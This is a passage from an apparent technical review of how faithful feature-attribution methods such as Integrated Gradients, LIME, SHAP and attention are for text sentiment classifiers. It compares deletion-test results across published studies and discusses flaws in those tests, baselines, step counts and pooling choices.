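| Occlusion | 0.794 | 0.832 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Gradient | 0.706 | 0.835 | 0.577 | 0.770 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.452 | 0.913 | 0.283 | 0.819 |
| LIME | 0.408 | 0.890 | 0.299 | 0.817 |
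| DeepFaith | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.759 | 0.806 |

Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP both approximate Shapley values. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline input and the text. Kernel SHAP, like LIME, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for altered texts.

DeepFaith, the method Guo and colleagues propose, predictably leads on deletion. They train a network to produce scores that match the effects of deletions, using examples they selected partly for doing well on the same measures. Among the existing methods, Integrated Gradients comes first on the LSTM, though its lead over Gradient SHAP and occlusion is tiny. On the Transformer, it is about 0.1 behind both. Occlusion has an advantage in a deletion test because its scores are the effects of deleting single words. Gradient SHAP has no such advantage and is closely related to Integrated Gradients, so the gap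 between those two may be partly due to their settings.

We can't conclude much about LIME and Kernel SHAP from their low deletion scores, because Guo and colleagues gave each method only ten altered texts per review, for inputs of up to 500 tokens. Ten outputs can't determine hundreds of word scores, so the rankings may have been close to random. Yet these two methods also have the highest insertion scores in the table, ahead of Integrated Gradients by 0.05 or more. Either their rankings were better than the deletion test suggests, or good rankings did not lead to higher insertion scores on these models. Scores for a random ranking would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the tables don't include them.

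This paper's appendix also prints identical figures for two different image tasks, evidently a copying error. The error doesn't affect the IMDb results, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences in the paper.

Another 2025 comparison, *EvalxNLP* by Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, gave a different method, DeepLIFT, the best overall faithfulness scores. The paper presents a software library rather than an attribution method, so the team has less at stake in which method wins. They applied eight methods to a version of XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned for sentiment, using a dataset of 2,000 movie reviews. Two of the library's four faithfulness measures track how the model's performance falls when the highest-scoring tokens are dropped or masked. The other two are soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly blank out part of each token's representation by an amount that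 depends on the token's score. DeepLIFT did particularly well on these soft measures. Integrated Gradients led only on complexity, which measures how far the scores concentrate on a few words, regardless of whether those are the right words.

But DeepLIFT did badly in Guo and colleagues' IMDb tests. Its deletion scores were 0.517 on the LSTM and 0.338 on the Transformer, both roughly 0.3 below those of Integrated Gradients. The two papers used different models, reviews and ways of removing words, and any of these differences could have reversed the order. Neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a method for a new classifier.

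### How far above random?

Unlike the comparisons so far, an earlier study measures how far attribution methods are from a random ranking. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested five attribution methods and a random ranking on BERT-base, a Transformer encoder that they fine-tuned separately on each dataset. They used test sets of 1,821 sentences from SST, 2,500 reviews from IMDb and 38,000 reviews from Yelp. They were not promoting an attribution method of their own.

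Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted or kept the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and expressed the results relative to an input of all-zero embeddings. Suppose the classifier in the worked example gives this blank input a probability of 0.50, which is 0.40 lower than for the whole review. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability by 0.30, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Keeping only "superb" preserves 0.30 of the 0.40, so normalised sufficiency is also 0.75. Higher is now better for both measures, and they restrict both to the range from 0 to 1.

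Each cell below gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second.

| Method | SST | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.19 / 0.38 | 0.16 / 0.32 | 0.12 / 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.23 / 0.36 | 0.15 / 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 / 0.41 | 0.24 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.25 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.25 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.29 |
| Attention | 0.22 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.31 |
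| Scaled attention | 0.39 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.20 / 0.32 |

Integrated Gradients beats the random ranking everywhere in this table, so its scores carry some information about what BERT relied on. But it wins by only 0.04 to 0.08 on comprehensiveness and 0.02 to 0.04 on sufficiency. Scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, does better in every column. On IMDb its comprehensiveness is 0.32 above random, four times the margin of Integrated Gradients.

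Integrated Gradients scores almost the same as gradient times input. Chrysostomou and Aletras report results for 18 combinations of training and test data, including three kinds of Amazon product review, and the two methods never differ by more than 0.02 on either measure. Integrated Gradients requires many passes through the network and gradient times input only one, but in these tests the extra computation gave almost no benefit in finding influential words. The two methods may still rank the words of individual reviews differently, since averages can hide differences in both directions. The axioms in the 2017 paper also don't guarantee a better deletion score.

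The study doesn't include LIME, occlusion or Shapley methods, so the comparison with those methods rests mainly on Guo and colleagues' IMDb results. DeYoung and colleagues' own results don't fill the gap because they cover gradients, attention, LIME and random scores but not Integrated Gradients.

### Reviews from another domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras mainly wanted to see what happens when the test reviews come from a different source than the training reviews, such as when a company trains a classifier on film reviews and then uses it on restaurant reviews. The deletion scores often improved on the unfamiliar material, although the researchers had expected attributions to become less faithful, just as predictions usually become less accurate.

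In the table, F1 is a measure of classification accuracy that balances false alarms against misses. IG stands for Integrated Gradients.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Compr., IG | Compr., random | Suff., IG | Suff., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 90.1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| SST | IMDb | 84.3 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| SST | Yelp | 87.9 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
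| IMDb | IMDb | 91.1 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| IMDb | SST | 85.8 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 91.0 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Yelp | SST | 86.8 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 88.6 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients rises in five of the six cases where a model is tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. For the model trained on IMDb, it rises from 0.24 on IMDb reviews to 0.33 on SST sentences. The random ranking rises more, from 0.16 to 0.27, so the advantage of Integrated Gradients over random deletion shrinks from 0.08 to 0.06. Deleting words of any kind changes the prediction more on SST than on IMDb, so the higher score isn't evidence that Integrated Gradients explains the model better on SST.

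The random ranking's comprehensiveness rises in all six moves between datasets. Lower accuracy can't be the whole reason, because the IMDb model scores almost the same F1 on Yelp reviews (91.0) as on its own test set (91.1), yet deleting random words changes its predictions more on Yelp. Text length also changes between datasets, which changes the number of words in each bin.

Normalisation can also raise the scores in one domain when deleting the top words has the same effect in both. Suppose the deletion lowers the probability by 0.10 for familiar and unfamiliar reviews alike. If a blank input lowers it by 0.40 for familiar reviews, their normalised score is 0.25. If the model is less confident about unfamiliar reviews, so that a blank input lowers the probability by only 0.25, their score is 0.40.

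Chrysostomou and Aletras call the higher scores misleading. They recommend trusting an attribution on unfamiliar data only if it beats a random ranking, and they treat a larger gap as a sign of a more faithful explanation. Integrated Gradients does not meet this standard on sufficiency when the Yelp model classifies SST sentences, because it and the random ranking both score 0.41. Some other methods do worse than random. When a model trained on reviews of musical instruments classifies reviews of groceries, attention has a comprehensiveness of 0.22, compared with 0.27 for random deletion and 0.29 for Integrated Gradients.

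Subtracting the random score helps, but it doesn't make results from different datasets fully comparable. In the normalisation example, the gap between a method and the random ranking would widen by the same factor as the scores. Edin and colleagues object more generally that the best and worst scores any ordering of the words can achieve depend on the model and the text, and they name this study among those affected. On one dataset, the highest achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A margin of 0.05 over random deletion would be good if the best possible ordering were only 0.10 above random, but poor if it were 0.60 above.

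## Can deletion tests be trusted?

In Chrysostomou and Aletras's comparison, Integrated Gradients beat random deletion by only a few hundredths, and faults in the test could produce or hide a difference of that size. A deletion test measures how a classifier responds to an altered text, and researchers infer from this which words mattered in the original. This inference is unreliable when several words carry the same information, or when the altered text is unlike anything in the training data. The result also depends on what replaces the deleted words, how many are deleted and which model is tested. Most proposed remedies need extra computing or test a different model from the one that needed explaining.

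### When either of two words is enough

Suppose a classifier scores a review 1 if it contains "superb", "wonderful" or both, and 0 otherwise. Let a be 1 if "superb" is present and 0 if it is absent, and define b the same way for "wonderful". The score is then F = a + b − ab. To explain a review that contains both words, Integrated Gradients raises a and b together from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which falls from 1 to 0 as b rises and averages ½. The same is true for b, so each word gets an attribution of ½.

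But deleting either word alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both words 0. Gradient times input does too, because F is flat at (1, 1). A test that deletes only the word Integrated Gradients scores highest would make that word look as unimportant as "the", while a test that keeps only that word would show that it preserves the whole score.

When the example includes a third word, which method wins depends on the test. Suppose the probability of "positive" starts at 0.50, rises by 0.30 if the text contains "superb", "wonderful" or both, and rises by 0.10 if it contains "funny". The review "Superb, wonderful, funny" then gets 0.90. Integrated Gradients gives the three words 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, which ranks "funny" last, while occlusion gives them 0, 0 and 0.10, which ranks it first.

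| Words deleted or kept | Compr., Integrated Gradients | Compr., occlusion | Suff., Integrated Gradients | Suff., occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

On comprehensiveness, occlusion scores better with one word and Integrated Gradients scores better with two. On sufficiency, the order is reversed. Averaging over both sizes puts Integrated Gradients slightly ahead on both measures, which is one reason to average, but the average doesn't show that the two methods' explanations of the review differ.

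One remedy is to recompute the attribution after each deletion. Once "superb" is deleted, "wonderful" contributes the full 0.30, and any sensible method will rank it first. But the test then evaluates a series of attributions for shorter and shorter texts, whereas a user sees one list of scores for the full review.

### When the altered text is strange

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) worried that a prediction score might fall only because the altered input was unnatural. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) repeat the objection for text in *ICE*, a framework for testing attributions, citing Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021).

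Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a systematic form of the problem. In their example, a classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumour was still visible. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure this bias, comparing how often a model predicts each class on intact inputs and on randomly masked ones. The divergence is zero if the frequencies match.

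A sentiment classifier might call half of a set of reviews negative, but 80 per cent of them negative once half the words are masked. The KL divergence of the masked predictions from the original ones is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. For reviews predicted to be positive, masking almost any word lowers the probability of the predicted class, so even a poor attribution looks comprehensive. For reviews predicted to be negative, masking raises that probability, so a good attribution may look useless.

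Comparing each attribution with a random ranking removes only the part of this effect that is the same for both. The rest remains because deleting some sets of words leaves stranger text than deleting others.

Other remedies change the model. Basu and Chakraborty describe F-Fidelity, a method by Zheng and colleagues (2025), which fine-tunes the classifier on altered inputs and then tests the attributions on the adapted version. This requires access to the model's weights and a new round of fine-tuning for each dataset. The adapted classifier may also rely on different words from the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead describes a model trained with masks from the start, and claims that this makes text with missing words familiar to the model by construction. This approach doesn't help with a classifier already trained in the usual way.

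Sridhar and colleagues propose a fix that takes less computation. They leave the classifier unchanged and adjust its output scores z to Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the adjusted output for a masked input matches the original prediction for the intact one. With two classes, this means fitting only six numbers. Such a small correction can undo a general drift towards "negative", but it can't recover the meaning of a deleted word. Its target is also awkward for a deletion test, because it pushes predictions on masked text back towards the original class, and the test measures the fall away from that class. In addition, the language experiments used medical exam questions rather than sentiment data, and the improvement in explanations was on brain scans.

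### Retraining after every deletion

A more thorough answer to the strangeness problem is to retrain the classifier on the altered texts, so that they are no longer strange. Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach for images under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text and combined it with recomputed attributions to deal with redundancy. Their procedure, Recursive ROAR, works as follows:

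1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every text.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10 per cent of tokens in each text with a mask token.
3. Retrain the classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance.
4. Compute new attributions with the retrained classifier, mask another 10 per cent, and repeat until every token is masked.

The baseline is the same procedure with randomly chosen tokens. If an attribution method finds words that matter, performance should fall faster when those words are masked than when random ones are. On artificial data with sixteen features, four of which carried the same useful information, the recursive version, which recomputes its scores as features are removed, matched the ideal order of removal, while the version that never recomputed them did worse.

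Madsen and colleagues summarise the two curves as the area between them divided by the largest area possible, which would arise if performance fell to its fully masked level as soon as masking began. Suppose performance under random masking is 0.93, 0.73 and 0.33 with 0, 50 and 100 per cent of tokens masked, and the attribution method lowers the middle figure to 0.53. The area between the curves is 0.10 and the largest possible area is 0.35, so the score is 29 per cent. A score of zero means the attribution method does no better than random masking, and a negative score means it does worse.

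They tested an LSTM with an attention layer and RoBERTa, a Transformer encoder, and trained each five times. The table gives the average scores in per cent for the two sentiment datasets and for bAbI-3, an artificial task in which the model must combine three sentences to answer a question. They did not test attention on RoBERTa, which has many attention layers and no single agreed way to combine them.

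| Method | SST, LSTM | SST, RoBERTa | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, RoBERTa | bAbI-3, LSTM | bAbI-3, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 37.8 | 32.9 | 32.5 | 35.1 | 25.9 | −27.9 |
| Gradient times input | 28.0 | 18.6 | 28.4 | 16.9 | 53.9 | 22.4 |
| Gradient | 7.6 | 26.1 | 3.1 | 25.4 | 73.0 | 34.0 |
| Attention | 15.7 | – | 29.8 | – | 77.7 | – |

Integrated Gradients has the highest score in all four sentiment columns. Its lead is clear with RoBERTa but within the margin of error on both datasets with the LSTM. It comes last on all three bAbI tasks with both models. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, it scores 56.7 with RoBERTa and −13.9 with the LSTM.

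Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method deserves a general recommendation. They computed 50 gradients for each Integrated Gradients attribution and consider the extra computation rarely worthwhile, because the method is not reliably more faithful than the plain gradient. However, the sentiment results in their own table suggest that it may be worthwhile for that task.

In their appendix, Madsen and colleagues repeated the experiment by masking exactly one token per round, up to ten tokens. Integrated Gradients fell from first to last with the LSTM on IMDb and rose from last to among the best on the bAbI tasks. They say that the same conclusions hold, and their general conclusion that results depend on the task and model does hold. But the success of Integrated Gradients with the LSTM on film reviews doesn't extend to the first ten words masked, which are probably the ones a person looking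 at highlights would notice.

#### The label can leak

Retraining also lets the classifier learn from clues that the masking itself creates. Madsen and colleagues compute each attribution for the gold label. If "bad" is strong evidence of a negative review, the procedure will mask it in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones, such as those with "not bad at all". Any "bad" that remains then indicates that the review is positive.

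The leak can even raise accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 positive reviews and 50 of 100 negative ones contain "and". A classifier that guesses "positive" when "and" appears and "negative" otherwise gets 110 of the 200 right, or 55 per cent. If the test then masks "and" in the positive reviews only, a retrained classifier can guess "negative" when "and" appears and "positive" otherwise, which gets 150 right, or 75 per cent.

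According to Madsen and colleagues, this can make a method look less faithful than it is but never more. Recomputing the attributions helps, because the surviving "and" becomes important in the next round and gets masked too. They saw the effect mainly on bAbI and less on real text. Explaining the predicted label would avoid leaking the correct answer. But masking the words behind a wrong prediction could then improve performance, and the test would depend on the classifier's accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep gold labels out of faithfulness tests is therefore hard to follow here.

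The larger problem with retraining is that the test no longer concerns a particular classifier. Suppose a classifier ignores "wonderful" and relies entirely on "superb". If it is retrained without "superb", the new classifier may learn to use "wonderful" and perform just as well. Madsen and colleagues accept that their results describe a model architecture on a task, not any single trained model. A company that wants to know why its classifier rejected a review needs an answer about that classifier. The procedure is also practical only when retraining the model and computing attributions for a whole dataset take little compute. Madsen and colleagues left out SHAP because its attributions take too much.

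### What takes the place of the deleted words

A tester can cut words out, replace them with a mask token, set their embeddings to zero, add noise to the embeddings or insert other words. The choice can affect which attribution method does best, even when the model has no interactions between its inputs. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a linear model, whose output is a constant plus a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ.

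In a linear model, setting feature i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, the feature's weight times its value. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, gradient times input and occlusion all give this score, so all three are optimal when features are zeroed. Adding random noise to the feature instead changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, whatever the value of xᵢ, so the plain gradient is optimal for that test. With weights of 3 and 1 and feature values of 0.2 and 1, zeroing the second feature changes the output more than zeroing the first (1.0 against 0.6), but the same amount of noise changes the output three times as much when added to the first feature.

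A test that deletes words by zeroing their embeddings should favour the usual form of Integrated Gradients, which also represents an absent word as a zero vector. By the same reasoning, the noise test that Yin and colleagues proposed should favour the plain gradient, at least where the classifier is roughly linear.

The rest of Picard and colleagues' evidence comes only from images. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking changed considerably depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but 80 per cent of its score came from images far from anything in the training data, so they don't find this steadiness reassuring. If text behaves similarly, this could help explain why LIME and Kernel SHAP did so well on insertion and so badly on deletion in Guo and colleagues' IMDb tests.

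For sentiment, Basu and Chakraborty compared two ways of removing words from the inputs of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their test keeps the 20 per cent of tokens that an attribution ranks highest. It either deletes the rest or replaces them with passages from other texts, filtered to exclude words that would reveal the label. They calculate how much of the prediction remains and compare this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the attribution beats, so an uninformative attribution should get about 50 per cent.

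The table gives the average win rates for attention.

| Model | SST-2, deleted | SST-2, filled in | IMDb, deleted | IMDb, filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 | 52.7 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 | 59.6 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
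| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |

On the short SST-2 sentences, deleting words usually gives a higher win rate than filling the gaps with other text, by up to 9 points. On IMDb, filling in gives the higher rate for four of the seven models. For Llama 3.1, attention is barely better than chance under deletion but beats three-quarters of the random selections when the gaps are filled. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded input, while filling in preserves its length. The study's largest gap, 44 points, comes from a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

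Mask tokens made an even bigger difference. On 100 SST-2 sentences, attention's win rate on GPT-2 fell from 59.8 per cent when words were deleted to 12.9 per cent when they were replaced with a token for unknown words. GPT-2 never saw such tokens in training, and Basu and Chakraborty attribute the drop to degenerate output.

They recommend reporting more than one way of removing words and treating any difference between their results as uncertainty. This at least doubles the computing, on top of the 50 random selections per text. Filling in removed words with borrowed passages is also flawed, because the passages may carry sentiment even after filtering. Agreement between two kinds of alteration is good evidence only if they don't distort the input in the same direction.

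#### Integrated Gradients in the ICE tests

Basu and Chakraborty left Integrated Gradients out of most of these comparisons because it needs too much memory on large models, but they tested it on BERT. They used 500 texts per dataset and 100 random selections per text, and counted the texts for which each attribution beat random selection by a statistically significant margin. Integrated Gradients did so for 0 per cent of texts on both SST-2 and IMDb. LIME did so for 11.4 per cent on SST-2, and the plain gradient for 57.4 per cent on IMDb.

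The test may be too coarse to detect a modest effect, so the zeros don't rule one out. With 100 random selections, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the researchers applied their stated correction for multiple tests to all 500 texts, that p-value would be significant only if at least 50 texts reached it. An attribution could then beat every random selection on 49 texts and still get a rate of 0 per cent. The result is compatible with the small average advantage that Chrysostomou and Aletras found, but it doesn't support Basu and Chakraborty's own remark that Integrated Gradients shows "strong results" on encoder models.

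### How many words to delete

Changing how many tokens are deleted can reverse a ranking on real text, as it can in the three-word example. When Basu and Chakraborty applied their test to German sentiment data with GPT-2, the gradient did better than attention if they kept a tenth of the tokens (54.5 against 47.2 per cent), but worse if they kept half (42.0 against 66.6 per cent).

Large deletions also make it harder to tell a good attribution from a bad one. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) found that on SST, comprehensiveness and sufficiency first became better at distinguishing the two, then worse, as more words were selected. Their explanation is that a random selection from a short sentence soon includes enough of the informative words to be hard to outperform.

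Averaging over several sizes avoids picking one, but it doesn't solve the problem that Edin and colleagues raised about comparing scores between models. An obvious correction is to rescale each result between the worst and best scores that any ordering could get for that model and text. Finding those two scores exactly requires running the classifier on every possible selection of words, which takes about a million runs for a 20-word sentence. This is infeasible for a 132-word film review, so longer texts require an approximate search.

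### Can the measures recognise random scores?

Because nobody has a set of correct attributions, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) tested the measures indirectly. It paired attributions from real methods with random scores for the same text. A measure's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it rated the real attribution as more faithful. The real attributions came from LIME, deletion of single words, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

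They had a practical reason to do this, because the measures gave conflicting rankings. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", LIME came last of four methods on sufficiency but first on a measure based on how many words must be removed before the prediction flips. Integrated Gradients came second on both.

The table gives diagnosticity in per cent for BERT and for a CNN, a simpler network that detects short word patterns. It also gives the average number of classifier runs needed for one IMDb review.

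| Measure | SST, BERT | IMDb, BERT | SST, CNN | IMDb, CNN | Runs per IMDb review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75 | 80 | 71 | 73 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 71 | 79 | 72 | 76 | 5 |
| Monotonicity (do scores track the rise as words return?) | 76 | 76 | 72 | 77 | 193 |
| Correlation between scores and effects of deletion | 65 | 68 | 72 | 69 | 193 |
| Share of words deleted before the prediction flips | 65 | 72 | 64 | 71 | 79 |
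| Does deleting the top word flip the prediction? | 15 | 6 | 17 | 9 | 1 |

The last measure does so badly because deleting one word rarely flips a prediction, so the real and random attributions usually tie. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the best averages once a news dataset was included and needed much less computation than monotonicity. But on one SST sentence in four, comprehensiveness with BERT did not score the real attribution better than the random one. That failure rate may be acceptable when averaging over thousands of texts, but it makes comprehensiveness a poor way to judge the explanation of a single review.

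Diagnosticity is also somewhat circular. It assumes that a real method's attributions are nearly always more faithful than random scores, which is what a deletion test is supposed to check. If a method does worse than random scores on some text, a measure that correctly rates the random scores as more faithful gets a lower diagnosticity.

### Deleting words in part

Zhao and Aletras also criticize comprehensiveness and sufficiency for treating all the selected words alike, even if an attribution gives one a score of 0.9 and another 0.3, and for removing words entirely, which makes the text strange. Their alternative is soft perturbation, the partial blanking that Dhaini and colleagues' library also uses. Soft comprehensiveness sets each number in a word's embedding to zero with a probability equal to the word's attribution score, so a word with a score of 0.8 and 768 embedding numbers loses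 about 614 of them. Soft sufficiency uses the score as the probability of keeping each number, so the same word keeps about 614. Because these tests use every word's score, nobody has to decide how many words count as important.

They tested the new measures with Chan and colleagues' method and found higher diagnosticity than for the ordinary measures. Averaged over four datasets, it rose from 0.39 to 0.53 for comprehensiveness and from 0.35 to 0.46 for sufficiency. On SST, it rose from 0.41 to 0.43 for comprehensiveness and from 0.38 to 0.47 for sufficiency. But for Integrated Gradients on SST, soft comprehensiveness scored 0.40, while ordinary comprehensiveness scored 0.54.

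These figures are hard to reconcile with Chan and colleagues' results. Both studies tested BERT on SST, but ordinary comprehensiveness was higher for the real attribution than for a random one in about 75 per cent of sentences in Chan and colleagues' study and only 41 per cent in Zhao and Aletras's. Zhao and Aletras used attention and gradient-based methods but not LIME or single-word deletion, which score words by altering the text and so may suit a deletion test better. They also set negative comprehensiveness to zero, so if neither the real nor the random selection lowers the prediction, the two tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Either difference could contribute to the gap, but the results don't show how much.

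Soft perturbation can also reward uninformative attributions. An attribution that gave every word a score of 1 wouldn't distinguish between any of the words, but it would get a perfect result on both soft measures, because soft comprehensiveness would erase the whole text and soft sufficiency would keep all of it. Zhao and Aletras give an example that may come close to this, a news article whose words Integrated Gradients scored almost equally. The attribution got 0.997 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 for soft sufficiency, while its ordinary comprehensiveness was slightly below that of random scores. They take the contrast as a point in favour of the soft measures, but high scores for every word would produce the same figures. Avoiding this problem requires comparing attributions that leave the same amount of information in the text.

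Basu and Chakraborty also cite a 2025 study by Zaman and Srivastava, who examined faithfulness measures from a causal point of view and found none that worked across all tasks. Chan and colleagues' recommendation is therefore best read as limited to the models, datasets and attribution methods they tested.

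## How much do the settings of Integrated Gradients change the answer?

Users of Integrated Gradients have to choose a baseline input, a number of steps, a path, and a way to combine the scores for the numbers in a word's embedding into one score, though researchers running deletion tests usually treat it as a single method. Users also choose whether to explain a class's probability or the raw output score behind it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes eight versions, one for each combination of two outputs, two baselines and two numbers of steps. For "Great movie for a great nap!", two versions of Integrated Gradients gave "movie" scores with opposite signs for the positive label.

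### What should stand for an absent word?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero vector as the baseline for text. Other common baselines are the padding token, the mask token and the average embedding. Padding fills short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. The mask token marks a gap that models such as BERT learn to fill during training.

The baseline determines what the scores add up to. If the classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90, the scores add up to 0.40 with a baseline input that gets 0.50, but to −0.05 with one that gets 0.95.

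The choice of baseline also affects the scores of individual words, because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the word's embedding and the baseline's. A word whose embedding equals the baseline gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that an untrained padding vector could lie very close to some meaningful word. The mask embedding is trained to stand in for any word, so it should ideally be about equally close to all words.

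Enguehard tested both baselines on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Switching the baseline from padding to the mask token raised the comprehensiveness of ordinary Integrated Gradients by 0.11 to 0.19 on SST-2 and by 0.19 to 0.35 on IMDb. Sufficiency also improved with all three models on both datasets.

Gradient times input has no baseline, so its scores can be used to check whether the test itself changed between the two baselines. With BERT and DistilBERT on SST-2, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency stayed the same. The third measure, log-odds, averages the logarithm of the predicted class's probability after masking divided by its probability before. It changed from −0.454 to −0.263 with BERT, so the log-odds scores for the two baselines aren't comparable, but the other two measures probably are.

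Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) later found the opposite in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They tried all four baselines on a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The differences were small, but the mask token consistently did worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They chose the zero baseline. Their model scored agency rather than sentiment, and they ranked words by the size of their attributions regardless of sign. Either difference could explain the conflict with Enguehard's results.

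The advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero isn't enough to identify a good baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* reports an output of 0.05 for 25 mask tokens and 0.80 for 25 padding tokens. With a single token, neither output is near zero (1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding). Probabilities can't exceed 1, so these are presumably raw scores. A neutral input would need equal raw scores for the two classes, and a score near zero doesn't ensure this, because adding the same constant to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

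*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the mask token as the baseline for a model trained to fill in masked text, and claims that the whole path consists of states familiar from training. But masking in training replaces a token completely, so the model was trained on both ends of the path but not on the vectors between them. The paper also points out that models trained to predict the next token, such as GPT models, have no trained embedding for a missing word.

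### How many steps are enough?

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the approximate scores and F(x) − F(x′), usually given as a percentage of F(x) − F(x′). Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured it for ordinary Integrated Gradients with DistilBERT on SST-2. Lower log-odds are better.

| Steps | Completeness gap | Log-odds |
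|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | −0.984 |
| 30 | 3.4% | −0.950 |
| 100 | 1.2% | −0.933 |
| 300 | 0.7% | −0.940 |

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 300 cut the completeness gap by a factor of eleven, but the deletion score barely changed and was best with 10 steps. Enguehard found much the same with BERT, where using five times as many steps raised comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352. In Aghababaei and colleagues' tests, the comprehensiveness and sufficiency curves for 50 to 1,000 steps were almost identical. They chose 300 steps because the completeness gap stopped improving much at about that point.

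Extra steps therefore matter mostly to someone who interprets the scores as amounts. A deletion test uses only the order of the scores, which seems to stop changing after relatively few steps.

A small gap doesn't guarantee that each word's score is accurate. If one score is 0.1 too high and another 0.1 too low, the errors cancel and the gap is zero. A small gap also doesn't mean the baseline is suitable, because an exact integral has a gap of zero even from an unsuitable one. The percentage can exaggerate a small error when the outputs for the text and the baseline are close. If they differ by 0.01, an error of 0.005 in the total is a 50 per cent gap.

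### Combining the embedding numbers

Pooling combines the scores of a word's embedding numbers into a single score for the word. The standard choice is to add them up, but some researchers use the mean or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares).

In this invented example, each embedding has only two numbers, and the output for "positive" is 0.3 higher for the text than for the baseline input.

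| Word | Scores of its embedding numbers | Sum | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| film | 0.5, −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| dull | −0.4, 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| Total | | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.41 |

The sums keep their signs and add up to 0.3, as completeness requires. The means rank the words in the same order but are smaller by a constant factor, which is 2 here and several hundred in a real model. The L2 norm preserves neither sign nor completeness. It makes "dull", which counted against the prediction, look like stronger support than "superb". It also ranks "film" first, although the effects of that word's two numbers nearly cancel.

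Yet the L2 norm can do better on some measures. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) applied gradient times input to a Transformer on movie reviews and got an average diagnostic score of 0.432 with mean pooling and 0.676 with the L2 norm. They did not test Integrated Gradients, so the size of this effect may not carry over. The average also includes agreement with human rationales, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean greater faithfulness.

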